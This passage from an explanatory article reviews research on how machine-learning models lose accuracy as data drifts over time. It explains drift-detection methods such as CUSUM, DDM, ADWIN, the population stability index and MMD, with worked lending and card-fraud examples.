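Because the study compared models only one year apart, it could miss slow decay. A model that loses 0.008 a year would stay below the 0.01 threshold in each one-year comparison, but after five years it could be 0.04 behind.

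Averages over all patients also hide larger changes in some groups. When Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations, the share of heart failure patients who had one within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Among all patients, it fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. Ji and colleagues found some affected group in 93% of the tasks. But their program searched for such groups and could use the outcome to define them, so a hospital couldn't always have identified those patients in advance.

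### What the 91% figure counts

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports degradation in 91% of 128 cases, each pairing one of four types of model with one of 32 datasets. Fifteen of the datasets record flight delays at different US airports, and 11 record the prices of individual stocks. The other six cover delays at four hospital outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. Many of these datasets are closely related, and one bad year for airlines or stocks can affect a dozen of them, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how common degradation is among models in general.

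For each pairing, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. They trained a model on the year of data before a random date, tested it some time later, and divided its later error by its error at the time of training:

relative error = MSE(t + age) / MSE(t)

MSE is the mean squared error. The measure doesn't compare the aging model with a freshly trained one, which is a particular problem for stocks. If a stock trades at $50 and forecasts are typically off by 1%, the error is 50 cents. At $100, the same 1% is a dollar, and the squared error is four times as large even if the model is no worse. Vela and colleagues also don't state how large a rise in error counts as degradation.

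They also found that different models can lose accuracy at very different rates on the same data. On one weather dataset, a neural network did well for about a year and then failed, while a linear model stayed accurate for several years. In some of the airport and hospital data, error rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so an older model isn't always less accurate.

The researchers chose datasets with no abrupt changes in the outcome, and they concluded that drift alone can't explain aging. They are right that the choice of model matters, but a frozen model's expected error depends only on the model and on P(X,Y), so it can't rise unless P(X,Y) changes. Even if a plot of the outcome is smooth, the inputs or their relationship to the outcome may have changed.

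### Photographs, patients and headlines

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a widely used set of tests for how model performance declines over time. They trained models on earlier years, then tested them on unused cases from those years and on later cases. To check whether the later cases were just harder, they also trained models on a mixture of all periods. The table shows their results for ordinary training, measured by AUROC for predicting hospital deaths and by accuracy for the other tasks.

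| Prediction | Old model, same period | Old model, later period | Mixed training, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook photo | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital | 0.909 | 0.729 | 0.910 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

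The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average about 15% of the starting score. In five of the six tasks, mixed training recovered most of the loss, so the main problem was the age of the training data. In the sixth, readmission, mixed training did worse than the old model, so the drop isn't good evidence of aging, although Yao and colleagues count it as such.

The result for hospital deaths is also uncertain because the later score varied by about 0.09 between runs. Some of the drop in score may come from the 2015 change in US diagnosis codes, since the models used these codes as inputs and the change happened during the later period.

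Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 were less accurate on photos from the early 1980s than on photos from the early 1990s, so their accuracy didn't fall steadily with time.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, reexamined the yearbook and satellite data. They divided the old model's accuracy, A(t,u), by a fresh model's, A(u,u), so a ratio of 1 means the old model is as accurate as a fresh one. For one method, accuracy on the yearbook photos fell from about 99% around 1970 to 77% in the following years, but the ratio was still about 90%. That implies a fresh model would have scored about 86%, so harder photographs account for roughly 13 of the 22 lost points.

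This seems to conflict with the 94.6% that Yao and colleagues got from mixed training. The amount of training data may explain the difference. The collection has only about 400 photos a year, so a model trained on a single year may do badly because it has too few examples, which would make that year seem harder than it is.

On the satellite images, models that Iovine and colleagues updated year by year kept at least 60% of a fresh model's accuracy for an average of 5.1 years after their last update. This threshold is low because fresh models were right only about a third of the time. Iovine and colleagues also suggest that adaptation becomes ineffective beyond a common limit of about six years. But they tested models only up to six years ahead and recorded a 7 whenever they detected no significant change by then, so an average near six mostly reflects the length of the test.

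*Drift Happens* (2026) uses a "forgetting curve," which averages accuracy over all pairs of training and test periods that are the same length of time apart. Averaging prevents one unusually hard year from distorting the result, but it only partly removes the effect of a trend in difficulty, because the longest gaps always pair the earliest training data with the latest tests.

### Fraud and other tabular data

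Retraining may recover little of the lost accuracy. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that a fixed fraud-detection model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. F1 combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the fixed one, but the best of them reached only 0.22 in the last period.

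Most of the drop therefore had a cause that retraining couldn't fix. The steepest drop came as the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers F1 even if the model works as well as before, but such a small change probably explains only part of the drop.

Whether new data can help also depends on which part of the distribution has changed. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and found that the most common changes were in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Collecting more old records can't correct such a change. But the study covers differences between places as well as between years, so it is only indirect evidence of how models lose accuracy over time.

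### What is old data worth?

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measure aging by how much current data would give a model the same accuracy as the old data. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to predict the next word in posts from the website Reddit. After seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful for this task as about 50 megabytes of current text.

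They also proved that even an unlimited supply of old data can be worth only a limited amount of current data. Suppose the default rate in the lender's group B has just risen from 10% to 20%, and the lender wants to estimate the new rate. With n recent records, the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 / n. With unlimited old records, the estimate is exactly 10%, so the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. These errors are equal when n = 16, so millions of old records are worth no more than 16 new ones. If the rate had risen only from 19% to 20%, unlimited old records would be worth 1,600 new ones.

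Adding old data to new can therefore help or hurt. If the rate has risen by 10 points, pooling 100 old records with 100 recent ones gives the lender almost twice the expected squared error of using the recent ones alone. If the rate has risen by only one point, pooling halves the error.

Valavi and colleagues also show that the proportion of value lost grows with dataset size, so no single yearly discount works for every company. When a dataset is small, chance is the main source of error, and old records help reduce it. A large dataset has little chance error, so the bias from old records matters more. The result for 100 megabytes may therefore understate the loss for much larger datasets.

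*Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) argues that the rate of decay also differs between kinds of business, but it measures decay only for text.

### Language models with a fixed cutoff

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, so P(Y|X) changes whenever the same sentence should end differently. For example, "The president of the United States is" needs a new ending after some elections. New words cause a different problem, because a model can't learn a word such as "iPhone" from text written before the word existed.

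*Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The gap between them widened from March 2012 on. Because both models are tested on the same data each month, harder text alone can't explain the growing gap. The paper also lists GPT-4 and Google's Gemini among the models that do worse on data from after their training period, so making models larger hasn't removed the problem.

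In *Wild-Time*, DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained further for each task, lost 9 points of accuracy on the headline test and 8 on the paper-title test. One cause was that phrases moved between fields. "Neural network attack" was at first popular in computer security but later became more common in machine learning.

Training on one period at a time, in chronological order, raised accuracy on later paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on headlines from 70.4% to 69.6%, so giving recent text more influence doesn't always help.

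These tests measure what a model learned in training. A chatbot that searches the web can find the president's name in a current article, so it can answer correctly without retraining.

### Sudden loss, slow loss and no loss

The largest losses tend to follow sudden changes. Yao and colleagues tested a model that predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins, using data from 2013–2016 for training and 2017–2020 for testing. The correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.36, compared with 0.72 when the training data came from both periods, and most of the drop appeared in 2017, the first test year. Ji and colleagues report that in April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its patient population and the model was raising false alarms.

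Slower changes can still add up. The satellite model lost 4 points of accuracy when tested on data from the two years after its training period, and the yearbook model lost 18 points over four decades. These figures don't give a general rate of decay, because a point of accuracy means something different in each task.

Some models lose hardly any accuracy. Yao and colleagues trained a rainfall classifier on data from October to April, and it was 46.1% accurate from May to August, against 47.6% with mixed training. But four months is a short test, and the neural network that failed after a year also predicted the weather, so we can't conclude that weather models last because the laws of physics don't change.

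Yao and colleagues left the rainfall data out of the final *Wild-Time* benchmark because they included only datasets with a substantial drop in performance. They left out the drug data because its change was too sudden. Those choices make sense for a benchmark meant to test remedies for gradual decay, but the benchmark can't show how common decay is. Published case studies probably overrepresent decay too, since a team whose model still works after five years has little reason to write a paper about it.

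Ji and colleagues chose their outcomes by how common they were, without first checking for decay. Their 9.7% is therefore a better guide than Vela and colleagues' 91% to how often a model becomes noticeably outdated within a year, at least for health insurance claims. But the 9.7% depends heavily on the inclusion of 2020.

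## How is drift detected when the true outcomes are known?

A lender that learns how each loan turned out can check whether its model has gone out of date by counting the model's mistakes. As long as neither the model nor the world changes, each new case is equally likely to produce an error, so the error rate should stay level apart from random variation. If the model keeps learning from new cases, the rate should fall. A lasting rise is therefore evidence of drift.

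The number of errors a model makes varies by chance, even without drift. A model that is wrong 10% of the time will usually make between 4 and 16 errors in a batch of 100 cases, so one batch with 15 errors is weak evidence of drift. A drift detector is a rule for deciding when there are too many errors to attribute to chance.

Any rule that detects drift from a model's errors trades false alarms against delay. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, a rule that raises an alarm after two errors in a row takes about 30 cases on average to react, but at the normal 10% it also raises a false alarm about every 110 cases. Waiting for three errors in a row reduces false alarms to about one every 1,110 cases but increases the average delay to about 155 cases. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* states the goal as a long average time until a false alarm when there is no change, and a short average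 time from a real change to the alarm.

### Page's cumulative sum

One of the oldest methods still in use comes from factory inspection. Inspectors used control charts that judged each measurement on its own. As Bourazas explains in lecture slides, this works for large, sudden shifts but ignores the evidence in other recent measurements. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of deviations instead, so that many small ones in the same direction add up.

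To apply this to a model's errors, let p₀ be the normal error rate and p₁ the higher rate that the lender wants to catch. Each case gets a score, and the total g can't fall below zero:

score = ln(p₁/p₀) for an error, or ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a correct prediction

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + score)

The detector raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold h. For error rates of 10% and 20%, an error adds 0.69 to g and a correct prediction subtracts 0.12. While the error rate is 10%, g tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it rises by about 0.04 per case on average. Because g cannot go below zero, a long run of correct predictions can't push it so low that a later alarm is delayed.

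The table gives approximate averages for three thresholds.

| Threshold h | Cases until a false alarm | Cases from the change to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 50 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 95 |
| 7 | 38,000 | 140 |

Raising h from 3 to 7 nearly triples the delay but makes false alarms about 60 times rarer. According to TU Berlin, Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986) showed that the cumulative sum has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same time to a false alarm. But the proof applies only when both error rates are known, and a lender seldom knows in advance how bad its model will become.

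The Page–Hinkley test, a variant of the same idea, needs neither rate. It compares each result x (1 for an error, 0 for a correct prediction) with the average so far, x̄:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − x̄ₜ − δ)

The test raises an alarm when m is more than λ above its lowest past value. The slack δ makes the test ignore small rises. CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default. The R function *hcp_page_hinkley* has the same defaults and applies the test directly to a stream of measurements, without a model.

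These defaults don't suit every model. If the error rate goes from 10% to 20% after 1,000 cases, m at first rises by about 0.095 per case, and the alarm comes after about 710 cases. If the rate goes from 1% to 2%, also a doubling, m on average never exceeds about 2, because the slack absorbs half of the rise and the running average soon catches up with the rest. A team with an accurate model has to choose a smaller δ and λ.

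### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), compares a model's error rate with its own best past value. It works with any kind of model:

1. After case i, compute pᵢ, the share of errors so far, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. If pᵢ + sᵢ is the lowest sum so far, store the two values as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ.
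3. If pᵢ + sᵢ reaches pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ, issue a warning and start saving cases.
4. If it reaches pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ, raise the alarm, train a new model on the saved cases and start counting again.

If the error rate falls back between steps 3 and 4, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 cases. Then s = √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, so the warning line is at 0.119 and the alarm line at 0.1285. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the share of errors since the start rises only slowly, because the 1,000 older cases still count. On average the warning comes after about 105 more cases. After about 240, there are 148 errors in 1,240 cases, so p is 0.119 and s is 0.009, and their sum reaches the alarm line. The new model starts with the roughly 135 cases saved since the warning.

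With 10,000 earlier cases instead of 1,000, s is only 0.003 and the alarm line drops to 0.109. The alarm still takes about 640 cases to go off, because the new errors are averaged with a longer history.

A long history does help detect small changes. If the error rate rises from 10% to 12% after 1,000 cases, p + s will on average stay below the alarm line of 0.1285, however long the lender waits. If the same rise happens after 10,000 cases, it triggers an alarm after about 4,800 more cases.

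DDM can also raise a false alarm at the start. A model with a 1% error rate has a 74% chance of getting its first 30 cases right. If it does, p and s are both zero, so the alarm line is zero too, and the formula signals drift immediately. A program that uses DDM needs protection against this, such as waiting for a minimum number of errors.

Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets with planted changes. When the right answers flipped suddenly, the gain was often large. On one such dataset, a neural network's final error rate was 48.9% without detection and 1.9% with it. On a dataset with gradual drift, the network's error rate fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although a decision tree's fell from 20.5% to 10.9%. A perceptron, a very simple linear model, mostly gained little.

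They also used real half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, from May 1996 to December 1998. A decision tree predicted whether the price was above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. The table shows how many errors the tree made on the last day and the last week when trained on different sets of earlier records. The bottom row shows the result for the best of more than 130 starting dates, which the researchers could identify only by looking at the test answers.

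| Training records | Errors on the last day (48 cases) | Errors in the last week (336 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 79 |
| Last year | 6 | 83 |
| Since DDM's last alarm | 5 | 67 |
| Best possible starting date | 5 | 64 |

DDM chose a good starting date for the training data in both tests. The result for the week is more convincing, because on the last day DDM made only one fewer error than the simple rule "use the last year". DDM never raised an alarm on census data from a single date, which shouldn't contain drift. This is encouraging, but one dataset isn't enough to establish a false-alarm rate.

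### Measuring the gaps between errors

DDM tends to be slow when drift is gradual. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), from 2006, therefore tracks the number of cases between one error and the next. If the gaps have mean p and standard deviation σ, and pₘₐₓ and σₘₐₓ are the values at which p + 2σ was highest, the method computes

(p + 2σ) / (pₘₐₓ + 2σₘₐₓ)

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks the mean gap between errors, p, and the standard deviation of those gaps, σ. It divides the current p + 2σ by the highest value reached so far, warns when this ratio falls below 0.95, and raises an alarm below 0.90. At a 10% error rate, the mean gap is 10 cases and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so p + 2σ is about 29. The ratio would fall to 0.90 if the gaps matched an error rate of 11.1%.

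The same sensitivity makes the method prone to false alarms. After 100 errors, chance alone typically moves the mean gap by almost 10%, which is about the size of the change that triggers an alarm. In their survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) recommend EDDM for gradual changes at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden ones, but warn that noise easily misleads EDDM. However, in *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams*, Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh (2014) note that on some datasets EDDM didn't detect gradual changes significantly better than DDM.

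### ADWIN: a window that sets its own length

DDM and EDDM average over everything since the last alarm, so old cases can obscure a recent change. A team could use only the latest cases, but it would have to choose how many. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, while a long one is steadier but slower to react. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that adjusts the window automatically, growing it while the error rate is stable and shrinking it when the rate changes.

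After each new case, ADWIN considers ways to cut the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops old cases and reports a change. The threshold is

ε = √( (2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′)

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, σ² is the variance of the results in the window, and δ′ = δ/n for a window of n cases. The user chooses only δ, which sets the tolerance for false alarms. Dividing it by n compensates for the many cuts that ADWIN tries, since one of them may look like a change by luck.

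Bifet and Gavaldà proved a guarantee for a simpler version that uses the threshold √(ln(4/δ′)/(2m)). If the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the probability of a false cut at any step is at most δ. If the true error rates of an older and a newer part differ by more than twice this threshold, the method drops the older part with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The guarantee doesn't require the results to follow a particular distribution, but it does require them to be independent, and in practice errors often come in clusters.

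The simpler threshold uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25. A model with a 10% error rate has a variance of only 0.09, so this threshold detects drift later than necessary. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 cases, the simpler threshold with δ = 0.05 takes about another 1,580 cases to detect the change, while the version that uses the variance takes about 670.

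Checking every possible cut would also be slow, so the practical version groups old cases into blocks of increasing size and checks only the cuts between blocks. A window ten times as long then needs only a few more checks.

The next table gives each method's approximate average delay for the same jump from 10% to 20%. The cumulative sum uses h = 5 and the correct rates, and the other methods use the settings given above.

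| Method | After 1,000 stable cases | After 10,000 stable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 95 | 95 |
| Page–Hinkley | 710 | 540 |
| DDM | 240 | 640 |
| EDDM | 190 | 1,900 |
| ADWIN | 670 | 410 |

The table shows that a long history helps ADWIN and Page–Hinkley detect drift faster, because they use it as a more precise baseline, but slows DDM and EDDM, which mix it with the new cases. EDDM becomes ten times slower. The table can't be used to rank the methods because their false-alarm rates are very different at these settings.

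Most later detectors refine these ideas. The Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method, from 2016, compares the error rate in a short window of recent cases with its lowest level so far, so old cases can't dilute a change. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods* (2017) adds heavier weights for newer cases. Pears and colleagues use a random sample of all cases since the last change as the baseline. Some old cases always remain for comparison, which helps with slow drift. False alarms are still the main weakness. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) found that current detectors miss few changes but often report changes that didn't happen.

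### Setting the threshold automatically

Someone must choose a threshold for each of these methods. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, argue that the usual goal of balancing false alarms against delay is wrong because users want accurate predictions. They prove that even a detector with no false alarms and no delay may not give the best accuracy. If the change is tiny, a model retrained on a handful of new cases can be worse than the old one. In the lender example, when the default rate had risen only from 19% to 20%, unlimited old records were as useful as 1,600 new ones.

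Their method can be added to an existing detector. When an alarm goes off, it doesn't commit to retraining but runs three models side by side for the next few batches of data:

- a model adapted on the batch before the alarm, in case the alarm came too late
- a model adapted on the current batch, in case the timing was right
- the old model, in case the alarm was false

The method keeps the most accurate model and adjusts the threshold based on which model that is. If the early model is the most accurate, the method lowers the threshold to the level the detector had reached one batch earlier. If the old model is the most accurate, it raises the threshold to just above the value that caused the alarm.

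Lu and colleagues added this to several detectors, including DDM. The table shows DDM's average accuracy when a neural network made the predictions, learning either from every batch or only after an alarm. SEA is an artificial dataset.

| Data | Always learning, fixed threshold | Always learning, automatic | Learning after alarms, fixed threshold | Learning after alarms, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
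| Flight delays | 61.5% | 65.7% | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| Electricity prices | 73.4% | 76.3% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| Power supply | 71.3% | 72.3% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| SEA without added noise | 97.2% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 97.7% |

The automatic threshold usually improved results, by about one point to more than five. It worsened them in one of these eight comparisons and in some others with different detectors. Lu and colleagues explain that a model can do better in the short comparison by luck, which then moves the threshold in the wrong direction.

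In the most striking example, a detector called HDDM-W was used with a simpler model on the flight data. It raised 36 alarms, and the model's accuracy was 48.6%, worse than random guessing between two answers. With the automatic threshold, it raised 3 alarms and accuracy was 58.3%, so most of the 36 retrainings evidently did harm. In a separate comparison with other methods for handling drift, the best version came first on five of seven datasets.

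The paper also proves that the best time-varying threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one. This result is weak, because a fixed threshold is a varying one that stays the same. The theorem doesn't show that this method, or any other, will find the best sequence of thresholds, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. The comparison phase takes up to three times as much computing and needs several more batches of outcomes after each alarm. Waiting for those outcomes is a minor problem for flights, whose delays are known the same day, but a major one for loans.

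### Changes that leave the error rate level

The overall error rate is an average, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a bank's model is wrong for 5% of payments in shops and 15% of payments online, and half of all payments are online. If the shop rate rises to 12% and the online rate falls to 8%, the overall rate is still 10%, and none of these detectors will react.

The bank could run a separate detector for each group. This need not increase the number of false alarms per payment, because each detector sees fewer payments, but it slows detection. With 20 equally large groups, a detector that needs 95 cases from its own group needs 1,900 payments in total.

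The error rate can also stay level when a much better model has become possible. Suppose 200 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers default. The lender's model can't distinguish them from the rest, so it predicts that everyone will repay and makes 200 errors. After interest rates rise, there are still 200 defaults, but all are among the 250 borrowers with variable-rate loans. The old model still makes 200 errors, while a new one that predicted default for variable-rate loans would make only 50. The colonoscopy model that Ji and colleagues tested also became outdated without its score falling.

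In fraud detection, the error rate is nearly useless because fraud is so rare. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a program that never reports fraud is right 99.8% of the time. If a model goes from catching 70% of frauds to catching none, its error rate rises by at most 0.14 percentage points. Drift is much easier to detect by monitoring the share of frauds caught or the share of alerts that are correct.

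### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A detector's delay is measured from when the outcomes arrive. Suppose a lender makes 50 loans a day and learns after a year whether each borrower has repaid. DDM's delay of 240 cases corresponds to about five days of lending, but the alarm comes about a year and five days after the change. By then the old model has judged more than 18,000 applications.

Late outcomes can also cause false alarms. A borrower who stops paying soon after taking out a loan counts as a default after a few months, but the lender can't be sure a loan is good until the year is over. If the lender doubles its lending, the extra defaults arrive well before the extra loans are confirmed as repaid. A detector that processes outcomes as they arrive will show a rising error rate even though borrowers are behaving as before. To avoid this, the lender can group loans by the month it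 made them and compare groups only at the same age.

*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Weigert Cassales and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcomes that arrive late from those that never arrive. If outcomes are missing at random, the main effect is to delay detection. A detector that needs 240 outcomes has to wait for 2,400 cases if only a tenth of them have known outcomes. The problem is worse if the model's own decisions determine which outcomes become known.

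In card fraud detection, investigators can check only a few payments quickly, and the other labels arrive late. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied two sets of European card payments in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. The 2013 set had about 160,000 payments a day, of which about 304 were fraudulent. The study assumed that investigators could check the 100 most suspicious payments each day by phoning the cardholders. The other payments got their labels after seven days and counted as genuine if no customer had reported them by then.

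So the bank has 700 checked payments from the past week and millions of older labelled ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared training one model on all of these payments with training one on the checked payments and another on the older ones, then averaging the two models' fraud probabilities. The table shows the share of the 100 daily alerts that were actually fraud, using models retrained every day.

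| Training data | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Older payments only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Everything together | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Checked payments only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Two models, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

The 700 checked payments were more useful than the 16 days of older ones, and pooling the two lost most of the checked payments' benefit because the older ones far outnumbered them. The checked payments are more useful partly because they are recent, and partly because a model had flagged them all as suspicious. A model trained on them therefore learns to separate fraud from genuine payments that look like fraud, which is the task investigators care about.

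To test how the models reacted to sudden drift, the researchers joined the October 2013 data directly to the September 2014 data. In the month after the join, the share of correct alerts fell from 75.8% to 39.1% for the pooled model and from 78.8% to 59.4% for the two averaged models. In another pairing of months, all the models did better after the join, so some of these differences come from how hard each month's fraud was to detect. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Boracchi and Alippi (2017) later reported effects of drift and of the rarity of fraud in more than 75 million payments over three years.

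The share of correct alerts is a quick signal of drift, and in the 2013 data it dropped in December, when cardholders changed their habits before Christmas. But it covers only the payments that the model flags. Even when 70 of the 100 alerts are correct, more than 200 of the day's frauds are among the payments it didn't flag. If thieves invent a scheme that gets low scores, the share of correct alerts can stay the same while losses grow, and the bank won't find out until customers report the fraud a week later.

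A lender may never detect drift among the applicants it refuses, because it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. Suppose group B makes up half of all applicants, and the lender refuses everyone in it because the model forecasts a 20% default rate. If the group's true rate then falls to 10%, the forecast is twice what it should be, but the model's error rate on the loans the lender actually makes is unchanged. The lender won't discover the change, however long it waits, unless it approves some applicants from group B at random. If it makes 100 such loans and the default rate hasn't changed, about 20 of them will default.

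## How is drift detected before the true outcomes are known?

A lender may wait a year to learn which borrowers repaid, but it sees new applications as they arrive. If the applicants no longer resemble those in the training data, the lender can investigate before any of the new loans default.

A method that works without outcomes can use only the inputs and whatever it computes from them, including the model's predictions. If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, their distributions also stay the same, so the method is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed.

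A change in P(Y|X) can be detected without outcomes only if it comes with some change in the inputs. For example, if the default rate in the lender's group B doubles but the mix of applicants stays the same, the scores stay the same too, and collecting more applications won't reveal the change.

Monitoring a model's inputs can reveal drift before the outcomes are known if whatever changes the outcomes also changes the inputs. This is often a reasonable assumption, since a recession that makes borrowers riskier probably also changes who applies for a loan. It is a poor assumption when people are trying to evade detection. Fraudsters, for example, change their methods while trying to keep their payments looking like everyone else's (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*).

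### Comparing one field at a time

The simplest methods compare recent values of a single field with reference data. A two-sample test measures the gap between the two samples, then calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. This probability is the p-value, and a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%.

For numbers such as income, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Write F(z) for the share of values at or below z. The test uses the largest gap between the old and new shares:

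Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 40% of the old applicants and 55% of the new ones earn $40,000 or less, and the gap is smaller at every other income, then Z = 0.15. Chance produces a gap this large about 2% of the time with 200 applicants in each sample, but more than 60% of the time with 50 in each.

The chi-square test handles categories. It compares the observed count O in each cell of a table with the count E that we would expect if both samples had the same mix:

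X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If 100 of 200 old applicants and 80 of 200 new ones rent their homes, we would expect 90 renters in each sample if the share of renters had not changed. X² is then about 4.04, just above the 3.84 needed for an alarm at the 5% level.

Banks mostly use a different measure, the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

To calculate the population stability index, analysts first divide a numerical field such as income into bands. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes the customary thresholds to Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Solozobov reports that the financial industry typically uses a single cutoff of 0.2.

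The next table shows the index for a field that started with a 50/50 split, along with two alternatives that du Pisanie and colleagues propose. The effect size divides each category's change in share by √(q(1 − q)), where q is its old share, and averages the results, weighted by the old shares. Overlap is the smaller of each category's old and new shares, summed over all categories.

| New split | PSI | Effect size | Overlap |
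|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5/49.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| 45/55 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 40/60 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 30/70 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 80% |

The measures rank the changes in the same order, but their cutoffs differ. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend treating an effect size above 0.1 as practically significant, so a move to 40/60 would qualify. Under the usual cutoffs for the stability index, the same move is not a substantial change, and even a move to 30/70 is only a small one.

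The usual cutoffs also ignore the amount of data. If a field has ten equally common bands and nothing has changed, a sample of 100 new applicants will give an index above 0.1 more than a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, chance would rarely push the index above 0.002, so a bank that waits for 0.1 will miss many real changes, though those changes may not matter.

An empty category makes the index infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Programs can avoid this by replacing zero with a tiny share, but the result then depends on the share chosen. If a category falls from 1% to zero, it adds 0.046 to the index with a replacement of 0.01%, and twice as much with 0.0001%. Values that never occurred in the reference data cause the same problem because their reference share is zero, so it is better to count them separately.

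None of these measures can identify the cause of a change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and runs credit checks on the whole population for its marketing, which adds one enquiry to everyone's file. The stability index rises just as it would if riskier people had started to apply.

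### Comparing several fields at once

Tests that check one field at a time miss changes in the relationship between fields. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are young and half want a small loan, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up 25% of applications. Later, all the young applicants want small loans and all the older ones want large loans. Both fields still split 50/50, so every test in the last section finds no change, although two of the four combinations no longer occur.

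Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It gives each pair of records a similarity between 0 and 1, such as exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. Then it computes

MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the two samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. In the example, with each field coded as 0 or 1 and σ = 1, the averages are 0.468 within the old data, 0.568 within the new data and 0.468 between them, so MMD² is 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, an analyst pools the records, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often MMD² is at least 0.10.

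The method compares every pair of records, so two samples of 1,000 require about 2 million comparisons, and two samples of 10,000 require about 200 million. It also becomes less sensitive as the number of fields grows.

Another approach turns the comparison into a prediction problem. An analyst labels the old records 0 and the new ones 1, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If it can't do better than guessing, the two sets probably look alike. Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*, used this idea for a detector called D3, which had the best average rank in their own tests. It works like this:

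1. Keep a window of the latest records, by default 100 old ones and 10 new ones.
2. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate the old from the new.
3. If its AUROC is at least 0.70, signal drift and drop the 100 old records.
4. Otherwise, drop the 10 oldest records and wait for 10 more.

Ten new records are so few that D3 can raise false alarms by chance. If the two sets come from the same distribution and D3 computes the AUROC on records that the classifier didn't train on, the AUROC will still reach 0.70 in about 2% of checks. With a check after every 10 records, that is a false alarm roughly every 500 records.

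Khan and Sadaoui note that D3 can detect only linear patterns of drift. It would miss the change in the lender's applicants, because no weighted sum of age and loan size separates the old mix from the new one. A decision tree could learn that young people with large loans and older people with small loans appear only in the old data, and would then reach an AUROC of 0.75.

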